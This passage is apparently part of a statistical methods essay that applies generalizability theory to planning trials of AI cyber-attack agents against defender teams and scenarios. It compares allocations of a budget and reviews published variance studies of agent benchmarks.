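Five of the seven plans have a standard error between 8.1 and 8.5 points, although they use from three to nine teams. Near the best plan, extra money reduces the error about as much whether the planner spends it on teams or on scenarios, so shifting some between them makes little difference.

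Suppose the planner has extra money to spend on the 6 × 5 × 1 design, which has six teams, five scenarios and one run of each match. A seventh team would cost 15 units, including its ten matches, and lower the absolute error variance by 3.4, or 0.23 per unit spent. A sixth scenario would cost 32 units, including its matches, and lower the variance by 8.4, which is a nearly equal 0.26 per unit. Running every match a second time would cost 60 units and lower the variance by only 3.3, or 0.06 per unit.

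When only matches cost money, an exact formula gives the penalty for missing the best split between teams and scenarios. Suppose a planner uses k times the best number of teams and 1/k times the best number of scenarios, which keeps the number of matches the same. The error variance from teams is then divided by k, and the error variance from scenarios is multiplied by k. The two are equal at the best split, so their sum grows by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2. The sum is 2.5% larger with 25% too many teams, and 25% larger with twice the best number of teams. The standard error in points grows by roughly half that percentage, and by even less once the planner includes the error variance from chance.

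Exams show the same pattern. In Sanders's version where questions, raters and marking all cost money, seven questions with four raters cost $2,840 and nine questions with three raters cost $2,760, and both designs give a coefficient of 0.819. Sanders and Eggen observe that changing the number of measurements usually affects the budget more than the precision. When only marking costs money, reducing the ratings per person from 36 to 30 saves $480 out of $2,880 and lowers the coefficient only from 0.845 to 0.830.

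A planner who can recruit only four teams can use them on six scenarios, and one who has only four scenarios can recruit nine teams. Either plan loses about 0.2 points of precision, so the choice between them can depend on which is easier to organise. Similarly, moderate errors in the estimated components may still lead to a plan that is nearly as good as the best one.

The fewer scenarios a design has, the more dropping another one raises the error variance. The scenario term is 210/n_s, so going from five scenarios to four adds 10.5 to the error variance, four to three adds 17.5, and three to two adds 35. Extra teams can make up for losing the fifth scenario, but not for losing the next two.

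### Why whole numbers call for a search

The formulas usually give fractions, and rounding them is unreliable because nothing in the fractional answer shows in advance which way to round each number. In the budgeted example, the best fractional plan has 5.6 teams and 5.5 scenarios, with an absolute error variance of 62.6. Rounding both numbers up costs 222 units, which is over budget. Rounding both down costs 175 units but raises the error variance to 70.4, which is worse than either nine teams on four scenarios or four teams on six. Five teams on six scenarios is also over budget, at 205 units. Six teams on five scenarios is the only rounded plan that is both affordable and good.

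Sanders, Theunissen and Baas found the same rounding problem in Woodward and Joe's method. For a target coefficient of 0.79, the method gives 7.8 conditions of one facet and 2.6 of the other, which round to 8 and 3, or 24 observations per person. But 7 and 3 also meet the target, with only 21 observations. In their later paper on budgets, the fractional answer of 8.8 questions and 3.8 raters rounds to nine and four, which costs $3,240 and exceeds the $3,000 limit. The best affordable plan has eight questions and four raters, costs $2,880 and has a coefficient of 0.834.

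Their solution is a branch-and-bound search, which splits the possible plans into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best one. In the cyber example, adding teams always reduces the error, so for each number of scenarios and runs the planner only needs to consider the most teams the budget allows, which leaves 181 plans. Suppose the planner has found 6 × 5 × 1, with an error variance of 65.7. Any plan with three scenarios or fewer has an error variance of at least 210/3 = 70 from scenarios alone, so it must be worse. The planner can therefore discard 147 of the 181 plans without calculating their errors. The other 34 can be checked in a spreadsheet, and 6 × 5 × 1 remains the best.

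The plan uses 190 units, and the remaining 10 aren't enough to add a seventh team and its matches. They could cover five repeated matches per agent, which would give some information about how much of the variation is luck. The formulas above require the same number of runs in every combination, so they don't cover a plan that repeats only some matches.

A search can also include practical limits. Sanders and colleagues use an example from Cronbach's 1972 book, in which raters scored the symptoms of patients with aphasia, a language disorder, using several subtests and several objects. The testers could reach a coefficient of 0.90 with only 36 ratings per patient if they used nine subtests, each with four objects and one rater. But only six subtests existed, and writing three more would have been expensive. With the existing six, they could reach 0.90 using eight objects and one rater, a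 plan that takes 48 ratings per patient but may well cost less overall.

A cyber planner can add limits in the same way, such as no more than four available networks or at least two teams. Sanders and colleagues advise setting each limit as a maximum or minimum, because an exact value often leads to a less efficient design. Woodward and Joe required exactly 400 observations in one example and got 40 × 10, with a coefficient of 0.9595. Setting 400 as the maximum instead gives 36 × 11, which is trivially better, with four fewer observations and a coefficient of 0.9596.

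### Methods for larger problems

Li and Qin (2022), in *A Novel Evolutionary Algorithm-Based Method for Optimal Sample Size Estimation*, trace the budget problem back to Cleary and Linn in 1969. They report that with a single facet, the answer was to use as many test questions as the budget allows. The problem becomes difficult with two facets, because money spent on one is not available for the other.

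An example from marketing research shows how the choice of facet can affect the coefficient. Marcoulides and Goldstein, in *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures under Budget Constraints*, use an earlier study in which 100 people answered ten questions about brand loyalty on three occasions. Asking five questions on one occasion gives a coefficient of 0.79. Asking ten questions on one occasion raises it to 0.84, while asking the original five on three occasions raises it to 0.91. Answers varied more between occasions than between questions.

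Li and Qin credit Marcoulides and Goldstein with introducing the method of Lagrange multipliers to this budget problem in 1990, for crossed designs with two or three facets. The method finds the allocation at which one more unit of money would reduce the error by the same amount whichever facet it was spent on. In the budgeted cyber example, if fractional counts are allowed, an extra unit spent on either teams or scenarios would reduce the absolute error variance by about 0.27. Spent on reruns, it would reduce the variance by only about 0.11, so the planner should buy no more than the one run that each combination needs.

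Marcoulides (1993) applied the budget constraint to a related quantity, mean error variance, which reflects both measurement error and a study's statistical power. Li and Qin credit the same article with the first discussion of several cost functions. In 2014, Meyer, Liu and Mashburn extended the Lagrange method to nested designs, with an example from teaching evaluation. Their extension matters for cyber trials where each team can defend only its own employer's network, because nesting changes both the cost and error formulas. Li's *New roles of Lagrange multiplier method in generalizability theory* (2024) derives formulas for three more complex designs, because many designs with four or more facets still lacked them.

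Each new design or cost function needs its own derivation, and the algebra gets much harder as the number of facets grows. Li and Qin avoid these derivations with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from a set of random plans, alters and combines them, and keeps the better ones. In their simulations, it did better than three traditional methods on two crossed designs and one nested design. However, someone has to tune its settings, and because the search is random, the plan it finds isn't guaranteed to be the best. When the only choices are the numbers of teams, scenarios and reruns, a planner can check every plan within the budget and be certain of finding the best one.

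## How does the best allocation depend on the claim?

The plan with six teams and five scenarios was best for accurately estimating two agents' scores against teams and networks in general. A planner might instead want to report that agent A beats agent B, that A exceeds a risk threshold, or that A can break into one named network. The table shows the best use of the same 200 units for each claim, at the same invented prices of 20 units for a scenario, 5 for a team and 2 for a match that both agents play.

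| Claim | Error that applies | Best plan (teams × scenarios × runs) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | relative error, once for each agent | 6 × 5 × 1 | 7.8 points in the gap |
| A completes a given share of an attack | absolute error | 6 × 5 × 1 | 8.1 points |
| A exceeds a risk threshold | absolute error, set against the distance to the threshold | 6 × 5 × 1 | 8.1 points |
| A can break into one named network | absolute error with the scenario fixed | 20 × 1 × 2 | 3.5 points |

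### Comparing two agents

Only the relative error matters here, because both agents meet the same teams on the same networks. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, turns it into a minimum detectable difference:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

An observed gap larger than the minimum detectable difference is statistically significant by the usual 95% standard. In the 6 × 5 × 1 plan, σ²(δ) is 30.3, so the minimum detectable difference is 15.3 points. If the real gap is exactly 15.3 points, the observed gap will exceed it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the real gap has to be about 22 points.

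The formula doesn't contain σ²(a), the variance between agents, which is usually the hardest component to estimate. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments in which AI judges scored the answers of 42 AI systems. The uncertainty was about ±7% for the minimum detectable difference but over 100% for the variance between systems, because even 42 systems are a small sample. A coefficient such as Eρ² is calculated from that variance, so it is uncertain too. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, with only five models, reported a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which covers most of the possible range. A cyber trial with two or three agents would do no better, so its planner should report the minimum detectable difference instead. Calculating it still requires estimates of the interactions between agents and conditions, which are also rough when there are few agents.

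A planner can apply the same check to published results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 for the later version of Mythos Preview. With ten attempts each, the minimum detectable difference is about 42 percentage points from chance alone, so the observed 30-point gap is too small to show which model is better, even on that one network.

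In this example, the same plan is best for both the comparison and the score, but switching to another plan reduces their precision by different amounts. Running four teams on five scenarios twice each (4 × 5 × 2) costs 200 units and raises the minimum detectable difference between agents only from 15.3 to 15.6 points. The increase is small because differences in team strength cancel in the comparison, so having fewer teams matters less. A planner who only wants to compare agents can therefore repeat every match with almost no loss of precision, and can then estimate how much of the variation is luck.

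### Reporting one agent's score

The absolute error applies to a claim about a number, such as "Agent A completes half of an attack on average", because unusually strong teams or easy networks would make the number wrong. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all the AI benchmarks they analysed. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang chose Φ over Eρ² for 419 school pupils' texts because they wanted to know what level pupils of different ages had reached, which a ranking would not have shown.

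Mythos Preview's average of 22 out of 32 steps on The Last Ones, about 69%, is a score of this kind. The only error in it as a measure of performance on that network is from chance. Using it to estimate performance on company networks in general would add the error from testing a single network, which by itself is typically 14 points with the invented components (the square root of 120 + 90).

A planner who only needs a score for agent A can leave agent B out. Each match then uses 1 unit of the budget instead of 2, and the best plan within 200 units becomes seven teams on six scenarios, with a typical error of 7.4 points. Such a trial can also estimate its own absolute error, because the formula needs only the sum of σ²(d) and σ²(ad), which makes A's average differ between teams. The same goes for scenarios. However, a trial with only one agent can't estimate Eρ² or Φ.

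### Testing an agent against a threshold

Suppose a ministry requires extra safeguards for any agent that completes more than 70% of an attack on average. An error of 8 points hardly matters if the agent scores 30, but it matters a great deal if the agent scores 72. Brennan and Kane introduced an index in 1977 that takes the distance to the threshold into account. Writing λ for the threshold and μ for the average over all agents,

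Φ(λ) = (σ²(a) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(a) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ))

In the 6 × 5 × 1 plan, σ²(Δ) is 65.7. If the average agent scores 50 and the threshold is also 50, the index equals Φ, which is 0.70. If the threshold is 70, the index rises to 0.89. The measurement is no more precise, but most agents are now far enough below the threshold that an error of 8 points wouldn't lift their scores above it.

The planner doesn't know μ and has to use the trial's average score instead. Errors in that average tend to inflate its squared distance from λ, so Brennan subtracts the estimated variance of the average. With only two agents in the 6 × 5 × 1 plan, this correction is large, at about 125 squared points. If the trial average is 20 points from the threshold, the correction lowers the squared distance from 400 to about 275 and the index from 0.89 to 0.87. If the average is 10 points away, the correction is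 larger than the squared distance of 100, and the trial gives no good evidence that the average agent differs from the threshold.

Brennan's example is systolic blood pressure, with a threshold of 120. He uses the error-tolerance ratio, which divides the typical measurement error by a tolerance, here the typical distance between a patient's true pressure and 120. One laboratory reading gives a ratio of 0.41. One home reading gives 1.33, so the typical error is larger than the typical distance from the threshold. Six home readings reduce the ratio only to 0.53, still higher than for one laboratory reading.

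To judge whether agent A in particular is above the threshold, the planner compares A's distance from the threshold with the standard error of its score, because Φ(λ) describes only a whole group of agents. With an error of 8.1 points, A has to score at least 83 for 95% confidence that its universe score is above 70, and at most 57 for the same confidence that it is below. Scores in between don't support either conclusion at that confidence level. A ministry that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm may decide to treat an agent in this range as above the threshold.

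The plan that minimises absolute error is still the best one for a threshold claim, but the planner may not need to run all of it. Two teams on two scenarios with one run each cost 58 units and give a standard error of 14.7 points. That is precise enough to show which side of the threshold A is on if it scores below 46 or above 94. A planner could start with this small trial and add more teams and scenarios only if the score falls between those values. The margins should then be slightly wider, because checking the result twice raises the probability of a wrong verdict.

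Some users will find a probability easier to understand than an index. *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores* (Breyer and Lewis, 1994) estimates how often two versions of a test would give the same verdict by splitting one test into two halves. If agent A's universe score is one standard error above the threshold and errors are normally distributed, its observed score will exceed the threshold in 84% of trials, so two independent trials will give the same verdict only 73% of the time.

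The threshold also has an error, because experts usually set it and they disagree. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, used generalizability theory to compare two ways of combining judges' opinions into a pass mark, and concluded that the differences between the two might matter more than their similarities. If the experts' average is typically off by 5 points, the error in A's distance from the threshold rises from 8.1 to 9.5 points, and running more matches can't reduce the experts' part of that error.

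### Attacking one named network

A power company may want to know how far agent A would get into its own control network, whichever security team is on duty. The scenario is then fixed, so σ²(s) and σ²(as) drop out of the error, but the team is still random. Teams differ in general strength (60) and in how well they know this network (40). They also differ in how well they handle this agent (30), and in how well they handle it on this network (20). With only one network these effects always occur together, so the variance between teams is 60 + 40 + 30 + 20 = 150, and

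σ²(Δ) = 150/n_d + 200/(n_d n_r)

The network costs 20 units, which leaves 180. If both agents play each team n_r times, each team costs 5 + 2n_r units including its matches, and the company can afford 180/(5 + 2n_r) teams. The error variance becomes

σ²(Δ) = (150 + 200/n_r)(5 + 2n_r)/180 = (1150 + 300n_r + 1000/n_r)/180

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n_r. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives a square-root rule:

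best runs per team = √( (team cost × rerun variance) / (match cost × team variance) )

Here that is √(5 × 200 / (2 × 150)), or 1.8. In whole numbers, two runs per team are best.

| Teams × runs | Cost of teams and matches | σ²(Δ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 1 | 175 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 × 2 | 180 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 × 3 | 176 | 13.5 | 3.7 |

Repeating matches was a poor use of this budget for the general claim. It is worthwhile here because the budget no longer has to cover extra scenarios, and because a second match with a team costs 2 units while a first match with a new team costs 7. Under the rule, the best number of runs per team doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a company with a larger budget should recruit more teams and still run each of them about twice. If a team cost 20 units instead of 5, the best number of runs would rise to 3.7.

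Finding twenty teams may be impossible at any price. With four teams, the first term is 150/4 = 37.5, so the standard error stays above 6.1 points no matter how many reruns are added. It is 7.9 points with two runs per team and 6.3 with twenty, so the extra 72 matches per agent would reduce it by less than 2 points.

The best number of runs also changes if the company wants to know which of the two agents is the greater threat to its network. General team strength and each team's knowledge of the network cancel in this comparison, which leaves a variance between teams of only 30 + 20 = 50. The rule then gives 3.2 runs per team, and the best plan is 16 teams with three runs each. If the company only cares about its present staff, the team is fixed as well, and all the remaining money should go to reruns. One team and 87 runs per agent would give a calculated error of 1.5 points, but in practice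 the team would learn from defending the same network so many times.

A company should be careful about treating its network as fixed. Huebner and colleagues discuss the same problem with the scales teachers use to rate writing, which are fixed if the claim concerns one kind of writing course but closer to a sample if it concerns writing in general. A network with new firewalls and a new login system next year is arguably a different scenario, so a claim that has to hold after those changes needs a trial with several versions of the network.

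### When one success is enough

All these calculations concern an agent's average performance, which may be the wrong quantity for safety because an attacker who can try ten times needs to get in only once. If each run independently succeeds with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Two agents with the same average can differ in how often they take over the network. Suppose agent A completes 55% of the attack in every run, while agent B completes 50% in nine runs out of ten and all of it in the tenth. Both average 55%, but only B ever takes over the network. Generalizability theory treats the variation between B's runs as noise and averages it out, which hides the full takeovers that make B dangerous.

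AI researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a large gap between the two as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, so its estimated pass@2 is 53% and its estimated pass^2 is 7%.

Reruns are essential for this kind of claim. The standard estimate of pass@k from n runs with c successes is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain at least one success:

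pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For k = 5 and three successes in ten, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain no success, so the estimate is 92%. A planner might be tempted to put the observed rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ instead, which gives 83%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that this shortcut is biased. Both figures are very uncertain anyway. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the true chance in five attempts could be anywhere from about 29% to over 99%.

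It takes many failed runs to show that an agent's success rate is low. After ten failures in ten runs, a planner can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 26%, and at 26% an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. At the same confidence level, ruling out a success rate of 10% takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. The 6 × 5 × 1 plan has 30 matches per agent, but each match uses a different pairing of team and network, so together they can only put an upper limit on the average success rate across pairings.

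The main problem with the objection is that its 65% figure assumes a 10% success rate everywhere, but the rate varies with the team and the network. If the agent always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the other nine, its average is still 10%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen target have only a 10% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt. If the rate is 20% against half of the targets and zero against the rest, ten attempts at one target have a 45% chance. For a given average rate, variation between targets always lowers the chance that repeated attempts at one target will produce a success.

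If an attacker instead tries ten different organisations, each with a randomly chosen team and network, the chance of at least one break-in is 65% however much the success rate varies. The planner therefore needs only the average success rate, and the earlier advice to spend the budget on teams and scenarios still holds, with goal completion as the score instead of attack progress.

For a claim about repeated attacks on the same target, the planner needs the whole distribution of success rates, and estimating it takes several targets and several runs against each. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) works with a small number of runs by fitting a mixture of beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) to the success rates across tasks, then calculating figures such as pass^k from the fitted mixture. The planner can also make "at least one success in five runs" the score for each pairing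 of team and network. Each observation then takes five matches, and the usual formulas show how many teams and scenarios the trial needs. These five runs define the score, so they are worth doing even where reruns to estimate an average would be a waste. With live defenders, the runs would also have to be ones a real attacker could make, and a team that has just stopped one attack is likely to be watching for the next.

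To test whether an agent can ever succeed, a ministry must first set the number of attempts, k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent has any chance of success, however small. In that limit, an agent that gets in once in a million runs would count the same as one that gets in every time. The ministry should therefore base k on how many attempts an attacker could plausibly make before being locked out.

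The weakest version of the claim, that a model can take over a particular network, can be proved without statistics. Mythos Preview proved it for The Last Ones by completing the attack three times. AISI accordingly concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and did not claim the same for well-defended ones.

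### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Suppose every scenario in a trial has an administrator's password in a file that any user can read, but few real networks do. An agent that searches files quickly will do well on all of them. Its scores will hardly differ between scenarios, so the estimated error will be small and the coefficients high. These figures can't reveal the problem, because they are calculated from differences between scenarios and every scenario has the same flaw. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

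AISI's early ranges had a similar weakness, since they had no defenders to evade. Zero Energy was meant to be more realistic, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error had given the model a head start. Another hundred runs with the same error would have narrowed the margin around a success rate that may be too high.

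A failure can also be misleading if its cause is unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking such systems, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Psychologists have long known that making a test more uniform can raise its reliability but lower its validity, or how well it measures what its users want to know. Brennan presents Kane's explanation of this paradox, which also applies to the earlier hundred-match plan. The agent and scenario component counts as real variance when the claim is about a single network but as error when it is about networks in general, so Eρ² was 0.90 for the first claim and 0.56 for the second. If that component rose from 90 to 240, the first coefficient would rise to 0.94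 and the second would fall to 0.36.

Kane's calculation works because the planner can estimate σ²(as) by testing several networks. If all the networks share a weakness, its effect can't be estimated this way, and someone has to find the weakness by inspecting them. The planner can then add one or two scenarios without it and see whether the scores change. Each added scenario costs 20 units, while running every match in the 6 × 5 × 1 plan a second time would cost 60.

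## What have variance studies of AI agents found?

The variance components used so far were invented. The nearest real estimates come from studies that ran AI agents on large sets of tasks without defenders. In these studies, tasks correspond to scenarios and repeated attempts to reruns. Nothing corresponds exactly to a defender team, but the closest match is something outside the object of measurement that can change its result, such as an AI judge that marks an agent's answers, or the scaffold when a study ranks the underlying models.

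### How much depends on the task

Hardy and colleagues covered the widest range of work, with 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Their main analysis uses 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine of these benchmarks. The tasks include changing airline bookings, repairing software and reproducing the results of scientific papers. Squaring the published standard deviations gives the rough shares of variance below, where "agent" means the model and scaffold together.

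| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Agent | 7% |
| Difficulty of the benchmark | 31% |
| Difficulty of the task within its benchmark | 30% |
| Agent and benchmark | 5% |
| Agent and task | 9% |
| Remaining interactions and chance | 17% |

Agents' particular strengths and weaknesses, at 5% and 9%, vary about twice as much as their overall ability. The difficulty of tasks and benchmarks varies far more than either, and this variation is part of the error in an agent's score. For several of the nine benchmarks, the dependability coefficient Φ for the underlying models stayed near zero even with more tasks.

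These shares are uncertain. Most scaffolds appear in only one benchmark, so the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74. The shares also depend on the statistical method. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Hardy and colleagues estimated that the interaction between task and model accounted for 1% to 13% of the variance, depending on which of four regression models they used. A fifth method, based on distances between results, gave 51%.

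Rankings of complete agents were nevertheless very reliable, with an Eρ² between 0.935 and 0.994. The number of tasks explains much of this. The benchmark with the fewest tasks (33) had the lowest Eρ², and the one with the most (307) had the highest. With only five tasks, the same formula and the variance components behind the table give an Eρ² of about 0.70. A live trial with five scenarios would therefore be less precise than a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, even if its scenarios and agents varied in the same way.

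Drawing tasks from more benchmarks can partly make up for having few tasks. When Hardy and colleagues ranked underlying models across different kinds of work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They projected that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs. The pooled ranking also agreed with four outside benchmarks better than simple averages did, but only 6 to 20 models overlapped with each, so the difference could be due to chance. The projection assumes that adding a benchmark costs nothing beyond its runs. A cyber planner has to pay for each new scenario, so spreading trials over more scenarios will save less.

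Some tasks also separate agents much better than others. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, reduced the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark. In a pilot with 15 AI systems, Anand selected the questions on which the systems' scores differed most, which raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. A planner who only wants to rank agents could choose scenarios the same way, after running agents on them without defenders. But the chosen scenarios would no longer be a random sample of networks, so an agent's average score on them would be a poor guide to its performance on other networks.

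*NetConfArena* (2026) is closer to cyber work because its agents configure computer networks. The benchmark divides its tasks into categories, subcategories, templates and versions of each template. Subcategories and templates together accounted for a median of 37.5% of the score variance, more than the broad categories did. Labels such as "hospital" and "bank" may therefore be a poor guide to how varied a set of scenarios is, since the detailed steps of the attack could matter more. Some templates showed no variation, often because every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded, so their apparent consistency means little.

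### What scaffolds and judges suggest about teams

Hardy and colleagues found much lower reliability, from 0.148 to 0.841, when they ranked the underlying models and treated the scaffold as a condition that could have been different. It was lower because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and the models' relative standing changed from one scaffold to another. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, on an airline customer-service benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. A planner who ranks agents against the few defender teams available is in a similar position.

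*General Agent Evaluation* found a much smaller role for the software. Its experiment combined five agent designs with three language models on six benchmarks, and the choice of model accounted for 85 times as much variance as the choice of design. In the pooled data of Hardy and colleagues, models and scaffolds were equally likely to be the larger source of variance. The results may disagree because all five designs were general-purpose, while most of Hardy's benchmarks compare a general scaffold with one built specially for that benchmark. Three models are also too few to estimate precisely how much models vary. Defender teams could produce the same kind of disagreement between trials. Five teams that trained together would probably differ less than five teams from different organisations, so a trial using the first group would produce a smaller team variance component.

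Anand's judges are a closer parallel to teams, because a judge affects every result without being part of the system under test. All nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale of 0 to 5. With one judge and unlimited questions, Eρ² levelled off at 0.60 on the worst of four question sets and 0.79 on the best, because extra questions can't average out one judge's tendency to favour particular systems. On three of the four sets, two judges with 30 questions gave a higher Eρ² than one judge with any number. These ceilings imply that the variance from the interaction between system and judge was 26% to 67% as large as the variance between systems. A trial with one defender team has the same kind of ceiling, however many scenarios the team defends.

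The ceiling depended on which judges were included. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceilings rose to between 0.80 and 0.93, and the interaction shrank to between 8% and 25% of the variance between systems. A planner likewise has to decide which defenders to include. The team component may be modest if the claim covers only well-staffed security teams, but it will probably be larger if the claim covers every organisation with a network. Judges from different model families also disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so several teams from one employer could provide less independent evidence than the same number of teams from different employers.

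On one question set, replacing a generic marking scheme with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for an Eρ² of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a mark, raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986, but it also introduced a bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Planners of cyber trials might likewise need fewer defender teams if they improve the scoring before recruiting, although they cannot show the same defenders two agents side by side and ask which attack was better.

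Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared the error from AI judges with the error from reruns. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from a safety benchmark, eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions. General differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the error variance in the average rating. Their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%, and noise between repeats made up less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. The full design reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one wording.

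These figures describe the absolute error in an average rating. Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents at a computer's command line, shows that comparisons between models are also subject to error. The data cover 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds. The published margins of error accounted only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for differences between tasks and for models suiting some scaffolds better than others, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

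### How much changes between reruns

Rerun noise almost disappears from Messing's averages because each one combines thousands of ratings. It is one of the larger components of variance in an individual rating, and in a single agent attempt it can exceed all the other components combined.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the agent's instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and language model in 432 combinations, and ran each combination five times on every task. In 42% of cases, the same combination finished the task in some runs but not in others. They then analysed scores on three of the tasks, leaving out runs that didn't finish or did little better than a trivial answer. Differences between runs of the same combination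 accounted for 53.9% of the variance in these scores, and 60.6% when the runs that did little better than a trivial answer were included.

Wiedmann and colleagues concluded that a comparison takes about five runs per combination. By the usual formula, averaging five runs gives a reliability of 0.81. That figure is probably too high for a comparison of leading agents, because the real differences between the 432 combinations were wide. They ranged from an agent with no hints and a small model to one with a full recipe and a large model. If the variance between agents were half as large, the same reliability would take ten runs.

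They also found that extra time raised the average score of the largest model but lowered that of the two smaller ones, perhaps because a weaker agent continued with a bad approach until it had something to submit. Extending a match from four hours to eight could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents. The planner should fix the length in advance and treat it as part of the scenario.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured rerun noise most thoroughly, giving most models 64 attempts at each question. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single attempts that comes from differences between questions. The rest is noise between runs. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several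 documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

At the hardest level, about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results was noise, compared with 37% for GPT-5. The published figures imply that GPT-5's rerun variance was nevertheless about twice as large, at 0.09 compared with 0.04, although Mustahsan and colleagues take its lower percentage as a sign that it is more consistent. GPT-4o's results varied little because it failed nearly every time. Noise was a smaller share of GPT-5's variance, and its correlation therefore higher, because its success rate differed much more from question to question. A planner who needs σ²(r) should therefore estimate the variance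 itself, since the correlation can be high even when there is a lot of noise. With a pass or fail score, noise is greatest when the agent succeeds about half the time, so a scenario of medium difficulty needs the most reruns.

The study analyses one model at a time, so the differences it finds between questions reflect both general difficulty and that model's own strengths and weaknesses. It therefore helps a planner choose between scenarios and reruns when estimating one model's score, but not when comparing models. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more questions over more repeats. In their example, 400 attempts spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts spread over 10. The example assumes that questions vary five times as much as reruns, a higher ratio than any of their own results support. If the two varied equally, the reduction would still be 65%.

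*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* appears to show much less noise because it averages each run's score over 500 software repairs. It covers 60,000 attempts, with ten complete runs for each of twelve setups. The best and worst runs of a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words didn't make the runs more alike. A typical deviation of 1.5 points in the 500-task average corresponds to about 33 points for a single task and about 6 for a trial of 30 matches. By the same arithmetic, reruns accounted for about half of the variance in single attempts for the agent DeepSWE-preview and about a quarter for the agent Devstral-2. Both shares fall within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found.

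Stored responses can hide this noise completely. When Anand first asked the judges to repeat their marks, the service relaying the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of cases. The rerun variance came out as zero, and Anand discovered the fault by noticing repeated response identifiers. Anyone who reruns an agent through a commercial service should check for the same problem.

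### How the invented components compare

The next table divides each component by the variance between agents to allow a rough comparison between studies that used different scales. For Hardy and colleagues, it uses the figures for tasks within one benchmark, because cyber scenarios are probably more alike than a web-browsing test and a programming contest.

| Component, relative to agent variance | Invented example | Real estimate | Source |
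|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario difficulty | 0.8 | 2.4 | Hardy and colleagues, tasks |
| Agent and scenario | 0.6 | 0.8 | Hardy and colleagues, tasks |
| Agent and team | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.25 | Anand, six current judges |
| Agent and team | 0.2 | 0.26 to 0.67 | Anand, all nine judges |
| Three-way interaction and chance | 1.5 | 1.4 | Hardy and colleagues, tasks |

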